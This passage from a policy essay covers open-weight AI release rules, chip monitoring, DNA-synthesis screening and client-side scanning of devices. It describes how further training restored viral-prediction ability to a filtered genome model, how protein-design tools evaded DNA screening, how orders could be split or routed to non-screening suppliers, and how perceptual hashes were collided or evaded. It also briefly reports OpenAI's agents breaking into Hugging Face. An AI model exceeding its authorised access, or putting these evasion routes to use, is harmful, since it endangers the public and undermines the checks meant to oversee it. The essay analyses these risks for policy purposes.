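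Models of genetic sequences may be easier to retrain. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It scored 0.6 on a harder test, identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. These abilities fall far short of designing a weapon, but filtering the training data did not permanently keep them out of the model.

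Filtering looks much less promising against hacking, because a model learns to attack software largely by learning how software works, and developers want to sell models that program well.

### How much an open model adds

Many defenders of openness say that a release should count as dangerous only if it gives attackers something they could not already get from the internet or hosted models. Transformer found few concrete cases of anyone using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, though it mentions reports of some cyberattacks. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still fell short of OpenAI's hosted model o3, and added at most a little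 to the biological help that other open models already offered.

The comparison with o3 understates the risk added by the open model. A hosted model is a fair baseline only for the requests it answers, because its provider can refuse others and ban the people who make them. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each of ten releases multiplied the number of people capable of an attack by 1.2, the total would be about six times the original, and a 1 per cent risk of an attack would become about 6 per cent.

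Openness also has security benefits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, in July 2026, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points can hold for different defenders, since a technology company with skilled staff gains a lot from a model it can run without sharing its security records, while a small hospital gains little until somebody turns the model into a product.

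The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is governments restricting how the industry develops, and that open models can help prevent a top-down system in which the state could interfere with people's access to information. This is the strongest reason for somebody who fears mass surveillance to favour openness, since a government can pressure three or four hosted providers far more easily than everyone who holds a copy of a model. But openness also helps the state, because the publisher of an open model cannot refuse to let the secret police use it to analyse a population's messages, as a hosted provider can.

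### Developers and governments in 2026

DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in December 2026, but also set out when it would withhold them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

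- **Below the strongest existing open-weight model:** DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- **At or above that model but below the frontier:** it must test the model without safeguards, compare the danger with its red lines, consider releasing in stages and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **At or above the frontier:** it may not publish the weights unless it has documented a safety margin below the red lines.

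The tiers are defined relative to the frontier, which weakens them. A developer that trails the frontier by several months will rarely reach the top tier, and a skill that belongs there today will drop to the middle tier as the frontier advances, though it will be just as dangerous. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the committee. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that it has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management and teams. The policy does require staff to record a model's cumulative as well as its marginal contribution to risk, which answers the objection about small steps if they do so honestly. 程 also asks how DeepSeek will quantify a safety margin.

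The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking ability, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The report cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers.

In a July 2026 speech, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support had contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

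A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones. Any licensing scheme might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any such scheme should include free-speech protections anyway.

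The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safety work, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open models above this threshold are not exempt. But Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, three leading Chinese open models from the winter of 2025–26, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴, about half the threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but this is not automatic.

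Canada's AI policies can work against each other. Its 2026 AI strategy recommends open source as an alternative to dependence on a few proprietary systems, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). Bill C-34 would place duties on companies that run public chatbots, but no such company is involved when someone runs a downloaded model at home.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model too large to run at home, the most obvious chokepoint is the hardware.

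## Monitoring chips, cloud computing and biological supplies

A chokepoint is something that attackers need and can get from only a few suppliers. Governments can monitor those suppliers instead of everyone. This works only if attackers cannot make the item themselves or use a substitute. Growth medium for bacteria would not work as a chokepoint because hobbyists easily mix their own, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening, wrote the guide for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

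Advanced AI chips and synthetic DNA both come from fairly few companies. An attacker who uses AI needs only a few chips, but one who engineers a virus almost always needs synthetic DNA.

### Checking who uses the chips

Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that train AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Rules about these chips would barely affect phones, cars and ordinary computers.

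Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. A cloud company could ask each customer for an identity document, compare the name with sanctions lists, and record how many chips the customer rents and for how long, all without reading the customer's data. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks would give the police a name after an attack. They would prevent an attack only if the attacker were already on a list or feared leaving a record, and an attacker could avoid them by using a stolen account or renting chips in a country without the rule.

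President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. President Trump withdrew the order in 2025. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. These rules rely on developers to report their totals honestly, so some researchers want chips to record the number of operations.

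### What a chip could measure and report

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip that help outsiders verify how its owner uses it. To report computing use, a chip would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip, where the owner cannot read it, and publishes a matching public key.
2. A meter counts the chip's operations, and a counter that only goes up prevents the owner from resetting the total.
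3. The chip adds the time and its own identity to the total and signs the result with the secret key.
4. The owner sends the signed report to a regulator or outside auditor, who uses the public key to check that nobody has altered it.

The owner can still withhold a report, but the recipient will notice the gap if it knows the chip exists. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could also report the data and training techniques used, or which other chips they are connected to. Cryptographic methods might let a chip prove facts about its computations without revealing the developer's code or data.

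A chip could also help prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. This would help the United States find chips that smugglers have taken to countries under export controls.

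Offline licensing goes further, because the chip stops working unless its owner holds a valid licence, which a government could refuse to renew. O'Gara and colleagues describe these designs as options for governments and developers, but many questions remain open. A state could open the chip and extract the key. Design changes take years to reach production, and most chips already in use would lack the new functions.

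### Why chip monitoring reaches developers but not users

O'Gara and colleagues note that developers typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a frontier model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

Training a model and using one differ even more in the number of operations they require. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, 100,000 of them would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in 12 days, although real training runs take longer, while eight would need almost 400 years. Writing a million tokens with DeepSeek-V3 takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a billionth of the threshold. An attacker could get months of advice using less computing power than a small company's customer-service chatbot. If cloud companies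 treated the rental of eight chips as suspicious, they would have to investigate many start-ups and university groups.

Chip monitoring can still help prevent misuse by showing a government who is about to finish a dangerous model, before the developer decides whether to publish the weights. But its usefulness depends heavily on the reporting threshold. The three leading Chinese open models of the winter of 2025–26 were each trained with about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered a report under Biden's order. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies under the rule.

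### How a DNA company checks an order

Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence of letters they want. A virus's genome can be short, and the COVID-19 virus has about 30,000 letters, compared with three billion in the human genome. In 2002 microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch. According to IFP's guide, this cost $300,000 at the time, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

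Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Unlike an order for a pipette, an order for DNA shows what the buyer wants to make as well as who the buyer is. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, and it is hard to make at home. Sentinel Bio has an interest in this conclusion, but the comparison makes sense regardless.

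Companies that screen follow roughly these steps:

1. **Customer check:** the company confirms who the buyer is and whether they work for a real institution. It may look at their publications and at sanctions lists.
2. **Sequence comparison:** software compares the order with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. **Review:** if the software finds a match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use.
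4. **Decision:** the company fills the order, or refuses it and reports the buyer to the authorities if the explanation isn't credible.
5. **Records:** the company keeps the order on file so that investigators can trace it later.

According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the American rules of 2024 also required companies to declare that they complied and to protect their systems against hackers.

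Comparing sequences is cheap, and free software exists for it, but checking customers costs more. A study cited in IFP's guide found that a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. On a $70 order, the human check adds 20 per cent to the price and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 per cent.

A company that screens bears a cost that its competitors can avoid, while everyone benefits. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes that responsible firms want binding rules because a provider that skips the checks may win the order. Larger companies also have a selfish reason to want rules, since they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

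### Tests of screening

Tests suggest that the present system for screening DNA orders is weak. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately checking the buyer. A 2025 study suggested that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though critics disputed its methods. The IFP guide says that unpublished studies, including one its writers worked on, support the general finding. It also describes how they had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to a shared office, and the company asked no questions. None of this shows that the buyers could have made a virus, and the guide says its writers know of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

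AI creates a further problem because most screening software looks for similarity to known threats. A study in *Science* found that protein-design tools from around 2023 could rewrite sequences of concern so that the software missed them. Developers have since updated the software. Researchers also made a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way, and these did not reliably keep their function. An attacker using those tools might therefore have evaded screening but received something useless, though that may change as the tools improve. Some companies are developing software that also predicts what a sequence does.

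For now, using AI to evade screening is a smaller problem than companies that don't screen at all, because an attacker can order from one of them without disguising anything.

### Companies and machines outside the system

People disagree about how much it matters if a few companies don't screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that one poorly regulated supplier can become a loophole that defeats the system for everyone. The IFP guide rejects this reasoning and argues that screening by about 80 per cent of companies would be enough, provided that attackers cannot tell which ones screen.

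A simple calculation helps compare the two positions. Suppose 80 per cent of companies screen orders, screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones, and one successful order is all the attacker needs. An attacker who picks a company at random has a 28 per cent chance of succeeding on the first try (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If refusals have no consequences, the attacker can keep trying until an order gets through. If half of all refusals lead to an arrest or make the attacker give up, the chance of eventual success is about 44 per cent (0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.72 × 0.5)). That chance would be 90 per cent if only a fifth of companies screened and 18 per cent if all of them did. Reporting refused orders therefore matters as much as refusing them, and each additional company that screens lowers the attacker's chances by more than the one before.

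In the same calculation, an attacker who knows which companies don't screen succeeds every time, so IFP's guide advises against publishing lists of companies that do. But a rule that researchers must buy from approved suppliers is hard to apply unless researchers can find out which suppliers are approved, and then attackers probably can too.

The guide relies partly on deterrence and gives the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. Unlike car thieves, people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may not care about avoiding prison. Fear of arrest could still influence them, because their attack fails if the police catch them before the release.

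Benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, bypassing the supplier. Short fragments are also hard to screen, because they reveal less about the buyer's purpose and up to five times as many companies make them. An attacker could split an order between suppliers, each of whom would see only a harmless-looking part. Catching this would require companies to compare orders, and work on a shared clearing house has only just begun. Finally, someone who already has a live pathogen does not need to order its genome, so the guide describes collections of live pathogens as a chokepoint of comparable importance.

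### The rules in late 2026

The United States has the most detailed rules. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that replaces the 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software rather than rely on companies' claims, and new benchtop machines may run only jobs that approved software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for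 up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. This gap is serious because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, but neither has become law. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticisms that scientists made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed to split orders of short fragments, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part.

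The European Union has no common rule in force for screening synthetic DNA orders. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed one as part of its Biotech Act. It would cover every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the Union, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect adoption in 2027. National laws do not make up for the lack of a common rule. France, for example, has added synthetic DNA to its lists of controlled pathogens but has not told companies how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

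The United Kingdom relies on guidance published in October 2024, which companies can ignore without penalty. The guidance asks them to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

China has about a third of the world's gene-length DNA providers and no national screening policy, though some large Chinese companies screen voluntarily. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases worldwide, so foreign companies have a reason to meet American standards, but only if they want those customers. According to IFP's guide, a German company adopted better screening software because its customers needed to qualify for American research grants.

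### Comparing the chokepoints

| Measure | People affected | Attack routes covered | Risk of extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Everyone who rents advanced chips, unless small rentals are exempt | Attackers who rent chips to run a large open model | Moderate: a government could order companies to inspect the work too |
| Reporting of large training runs | A small number of developers | None directly, but it gives warning of dangerous models | Low while the threshold stays high |
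| Location checks and licences on chips | Owners of data-centre chips | Few: mainly smuggling and unapproved training | High for licences: a government could disable chips for any reason |
| DNA screening | Laboratories and others who order DNA | Most ways to engineer a pandemic pathogen, no cyberattacks | Moderate: officials could add to the list of sequences |

All four measures affect far fewer people than a freedom tag would and leave most of private life alone. DNA screening covers by far the largest number of dangerous routes relative to the number of people it affects. None of the four offers much protection against cyberattacks.

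Each system could still be extended beyond its original purpose, which is known as function creep. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed chip mechanisms could help governments suppress legitimate activities. They also suggest that chip companies could use the mechanisms to stop customers from training AI on cheap gaming chips, a purpose unrelated to safety. In biology, a government could add the genes that let yeast produce opioids to the list of screened sequences, and so use a safeguard against pandemics for drug enforcement.

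Linking databases is another risk. Under the new American policy, screening software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which could build a record of people who work legitimately on dangerous pathogens. Sentinel Bio supports a shared credential that researchers could use with both DNA companies and AI services. The credential would spare them repeated checks and make suspicious patterns easier to spot, but whoever ran it might be able to link the questions a person asks an AI model to their laboratory orders.

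### Whether partial protection is enough

Bostrom also suggests licences to discourage amateur genetic engineering, but says such measures provide only "partial protection against a limited set of possible black balls".

The best reply is that chokepoints may cover the most likely dangers. Almost every known way to engineer a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and Bostrom named AI tools for designing biological weapons as a plausible black ball. If engineered pathogens account for 70 per cent of the total risk and screening halves that part, the total risk falls by 35 per cent without anyone watching the general population. If they account for only 20 per cent, it falls by 10 per cent.

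Nobody knows how much of the risk comes from biology, and people may overestimate its share because it is the danger they already understand. Nielsen's point that past dangers were impossible to foresee supports Bostrom's wish for a more general defence. But surveillance against an unknown threat is hard to design, because officers reviewing video from freedom tags would not know which harmless-looking objects to worry about.

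The case for DNA screening will weaken as benchtop machines improve. A machine that could print a complete viral genome would let its owner make one without a supplier, and so without screening, unless the manufacturer had built in screening that the owner could not remove.

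## Scanning private messages and personal devices

An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home and buys nothing that suppliers check leaves traces mainly on their own phone and computer. Governments and companies have argued for years about scanning such devices, mostly to find child sexual abuse material. That debate is the best available test of narrow automated monitoring because the material is an unusually favourable target. It is illegal almost everywhere, hardly anyone defends it, and child-protection organisations keep lists of known images. If companies can't scan private devices safely for these images, they are unlikely to manage it for attack plans, which nobody has catalogued.

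### Finding pictures without reading messages

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device locks a message so that only the recipient's device can unlock it, and the company that carries the message can't read it. WhatsApp and Signal work this way. Most email and cloud storage doesn't, so the providers can compare customers' files with a list of known illegal ones.

Companies usually look for copies of abuse images with perceptual hashing, which turns a picture into a short fingerprint of what it looks like. This fingerprint stays the same, or nearly the same, when somebody resizes the picture or saves it in another format, whereas an ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel. A company can therefore search for copies without keeping the images, which would be a crime in many countries. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is a widely used example.

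Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own device before the device encrypts or sends it, so the encryption still works but does not hide the content from the scanner.

### Apple's design, step by step

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known abuse images among the photos that American users uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo library. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review published the same month describe the process:

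1. **List:** Apple collects fingerprints from child-safety organisations and keeps only those that organisations in at least two countries have submitted.
2. **Installation:** Apple scrambles the list and ships it inside the operating system, identical on every device.
3. **Matching:** Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its fingerprint with Apple's own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, and compares it with the scrambled list. The phone can't tell whether the photo matched.
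4. **Voucher:** The phone uploads an encrypted "safety voucher" with the photo. It contains the result and a reduced copy of the picture.
5. **Threshold:** Apple can open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account passes a threshold, which it expected to set at 30 matches. It can never open the others.
6. **Review:** Software checks the reduced copies with a second perceptual hash, and then an Apple employee looks at them.
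7. **Report:** If the employee confirms that they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the American clearing house for such material.

The matching step uses private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find what their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A simplified version relies on a kind of multiplication that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. Apple picks a secret number *a* and, for every listed fingerprint *h*, stores *a* × *h* on the phone. For a photo with fingerprint *p*, the phone picks a random number *r* and goes to the place in the list where *p* would be. It locks the voucher with *r* times the entry there, and sends Apple *r* × *p*. Apple multiplies this by *a*. If the photo is on the list, *p* equals *h*, so the result is the key that locked the voucher. Otherwise the result is useless. The phone doesn't have *a*,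 so it can't recognise a match, and Apple doesn't know *r*, so it can't work out *p*.

The threshold uses another technique, called secret sharing. Suppose a key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. You can't learn anything about the key from one point on the line, but you can calculate it from two. A more complicated curve can require 30 points, and each matching photo supplies one. Phones also send dummy vouchers so that Apple can't count the matches in accounts below the threshold.

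### How often it would have been wrong

Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash and got three false matches on 100 million ordinary photographs and none on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. It assumed a much higher false-match rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold for flagging an account, aiming to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

Requiring multiple matches before flagging an account prevents most false flags. If a billion people each had 10,000 photos, at the rate Apple measured, about 300,000 people would have at least one false match, but only about 45 would have at least two. With a threshold of 30 matches, even at Apple's pessimistic rate, an account would need nearly six million photos before the risk of a false flag reached one in a trillion. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is not quite true.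 Someone who takes 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene could get 30 false matches at once, though an employee would still have to mistake the pictures for abuse before Apple reported the account.

Attackers can also cause false matches deliberately. People extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software within about two weeks of the announcement. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) recounts that others soon found pairs of unrelated, unaltered pictures with the same fingerprint. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes an attack that forced such collisions by changing pictures slightly, and it worked on about 90 per cent of them. An attacker could therefore send somebody 30 harmless-looking pictures that the phone would match to abuse images.

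Apple had planned for this, since an innocent person would be reported only if the second hash and the employee both failed. But in a post on his blog Educated Guesswork, Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, noted that the reduced copy must be clear enough for a person to compare with the original. Strangers would therefore see the pictures of an attack's victim even if the victim was never reported. Attackers could also overwhelm the reviewers with false matches.

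Evasion was the bigger obstacle to catching offenders. Cropping, rotating or brightening a picture could be enough to change its NeuralHash. In a separate study of perceptual hashing on devices, researchers found barely visible changes that let 99.9 per cent of the images they tried evade detection.

### Why Apple gave up

Apple postponed the launch and dropped the plan in December 2022. In August 2023 the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group, asked it to reconsider. Apple (2023) replied that it could not build such a system without endangering its users' security and privacy. It warned that scanning for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance possible, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. Two years earlier, Apple had said that it would refuse requests to expand the scanning and that outside auditors could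 check the list.

American courts are still dealing with the consequences. West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 for allowing people to store and share abuse images on iCloud. The state says that Google filed 1.47 million reports of such material in 2023 and Apple only 267 (Maruf, 2026, *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*). The case went back to a state court in July, and Apple is appealing (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). Also in July, a federal judge dismissed a separate $32.8 billion class action under Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post (iClarified, 2026, *Apple Wins Dismissal of $32.8 Billion iCloud CSAM Lawsuit*).

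### The case in "Bugs in our Pockets"

Fourteen specialists in cryptography and computer security, including the modern encryption pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, set out the general case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, October 2021). They treat such scanning as a form of bulk interception because it searches everybody's device without a warrant or any suspicion.

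Critics worry first about who controls the list of image fingerprints that phones check against. Outsiders can't inspect it, since possessing the abuse images is a crime. An attacker could corrupt the list without bribing anyone. They could alter a real abuse image until its fingerprint matched that of, say, a famous photograph of the Tiananmen protests, and let the altered image reach a child-safety organisation. The staff would see an abuse image and add its fingerprint to the list, and phones would then flag people who had the protest photograph.

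Apple's design makes this much harder. The fingerprint would need to be on the lists of two countries, and Apple's employees would see protest pictures and file no report. Abelson and colleagues reply that governments can collude, and ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus both submitted lists. They also note that Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Apple's safeguards therefore seem to protect well against secret tampering, but poorly against a government that openly passes a law and threatens to shut Apple out of its market.

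Hackers can also target the scanner. A scanner inside one messaging app covers only that app, and offenders can switch to another. A scanner in the operating system is harder to avoid, but anyone who breaks into it could copy files, record passwords or turn on the microphone. In 2009, for example, the Chinese government ordered that all new computers come with Green Dam, which it presented as a pornography filter. The software also reported phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and its bugs let any website that a user visited take over the computer.

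Finally, Abelson and colleagues expect the range of targets to grow. A scanner built for abuse images can be extended to other images by a change of policy and to text by a software update. They also argue that cost usually limits surveillance. An American wiretap cost an average of $119,000 in 2020, so the police must choose whom to tap. Once a scanner is on every phone, adding another target costs almost nothing.

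### What child-protection organisations reply

Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, has called critics' objections to the technology "misconceptions", according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The foundation is a British charity that identifies abuse images and gives companies lists of the images' digital fingerprints. Hannah Swirsky, its head of policy, argues that the scale of the problem makes it a mistake to scan only suspects.

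A match is often how the police learn that a suspect exists, so scanning only suspects would lose many of the leads that scanning is meant to produce. Campaigners also argue that scanned users are not the only people whose privacy matters. Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative wrote to Apple that detection protects the privacy of survivors, whose abuse other people go on watching for years.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials in British intelligence, gave the most detailed technical defence of client-side scanning in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They agreed that it raises privacy concerns that deserve democratic debate, but thought the risks were not unprecedented and were probably manageable in most cases. They wanted people to judge specific designs on specific services instead of rejecting the whole idea.

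This reply is strong for known images. Companies have matched them on their servers for well over a decade, and a warning about what a government might do later has to be weighed against harm that is happening now. The reply would be stronger with evidence about results. Facebook reported over 20 million suspected cases in the United States in one year, and Abelson and colleagues asked the authorities to publish how many such reports led to investigations, prosecutions and convictions. Without those figures, Google's 1.47 million reports show that scanning finds a lot of material, but not how many children it protects.

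### The European Union's long negotiation

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which authorities could order a service to scan for known and new images of child sexual abuse, and for grooming, meaning an adult's attempts to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. Encrypted services were not exempt, so some would have had to scan on users' devices. Critics call the proposal Chat Control.

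In November 2023 the European Parliament took a much narrower position, which would exempt end-to-end encrypted messages and allow scanning only of suspects, with a judge's approval. Member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took two more years to agree on their position. A draft from July 2025 limited scanning to images and web links, but nearly 500 researchers still objected, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*.

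On 26 November 2025 the Council dropped mandatory scanning and instead agreed to let companies scan voluntarily. Italy, the Czech Republic, Poland and the Netherlands still opposed the text, according to TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen*. Critics quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, thought it would still push companies to scan by rewarding or penalising them for their choice. But the GEC Steering Committee, which speaks for a coalition of encryption advocates, pointed out that when talks between the institutions began that December, neither the Parliament nor the Council wanted to force encrypted services to scan devices.

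The dispute moved to voluntary scanning. EU privacy law restricts companies from inspecting private messages, so companies that scan them have relied on a temporary exemption since 2021. When the Commission proposed extending it a second time, EDRi reminded the Parliament in *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages!* (2026) that it had wanted the exemption to end after the first extension. In March 2026 the Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown private content by a single vote, according to a campaigner whom Tsai quotes.

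The exemption lapsed on 3 April. IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that services would lose the legal clarity that allowed them to detect and report abuse. ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* presents a letter signed by over 245 organisations and refers to devastating consequences. In July the EU revived the exemption until 3 April 2028 through Regulation 2026/1881, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo now scan under it.

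The remaining dispute is almost exactly one of mass versus targeted surveillance. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) explains that the Council wants to let services scan all their users if they choose, while the Parliament wants to oblige them to scan suspects. A sixth round of political talks ended in late September without agreement on this, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that by late November the Council was considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators.

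Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, then proposed doing both. According to heise online's *Chat scanning*, Ireland's paper of 27 November would make the exemption permanent and add orders to search individual users or parts of a service for known and new images, leaving grooming for later. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, arguing that adding targeted measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise between the two.

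The status of encrypted messages is also uncertain again. By late November, negotiators had provisionally left them out of the regulation. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* reports a warning from the German bar association that a document leaked on 1 December would remove their explicit protection from the voluntary scheme. Companies would not have to scan encrypted messages, but they might then be free to do so on users' phones. The same day, more than 600 researchers from 34 countries published a letter, the fifth of its kind since July 2023, urging negotiators to accept the Parliament's position. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but it is uncertain whether they will.

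This history only partly supports the warning about growing scope. A temporary exemption may become permanent, and Root.cz's *Chat Control* reports that France and Hungary want the regulation to cover grooming. Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovakia want it to cover only known images. But resistance has kept the Commission's most far-reaching idea, compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, out of both the Parliament's and the Council's positions. Scope can shrink when the public can see what governments propose, but changes to a secret list are harder to see.

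### New images and conversations

Matching known images is easier than detecting new ones or grooming. To find a new image, software must recognise abuse that nobody has identified before. To find grooming, it must infer from a conversation what one person wants from another.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker for both. The Commission's 2022 impact assessment relied on developers' own figures. Thorn, an American charity that makes detection software, said that when its classifier was set to catch 80 per cent of the abuse images in a test, 99.9 per cent of the images it flagged were abuse images. The 99.9 per cent figure depends on the proportion of abuse images in the test, which was far higher than in ordinary chats. Microsoft put the accuracy of its grooming detector at 88 per cent.

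The researchers who wrote in December 2026 say that nobody can currently build a reliable system for either task with error rates below a few per cent, and they dispute the accuracy that companies claim for known images. In an earlier letter, quoted in Breyer's *Danger to Democracy*, researchers said that every known algorithm for finding new images can be evaded. These are expert judgements, not the result of one agreed test. Abelson and colleagues calculate that even with an error rate of one in a thousand, companies would have to review millions of messages a day, because people send billions.

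Mistakes can also harm the people who are flagged. The New York Times reported that in 2021 Google's software flagged pictures of a boy's infection that his father, in San Francisco, had taken for a doctor. The police cleared the father, but Google did not restore his account.

### What carries over to attack planning

| Target | How software finds it | Reported error | Closest match in attack planning |
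|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | Compares fingerprints with a list | 3 in 100 million photos in Apple's test, but easy to evade | A copy of a known weapons manual |
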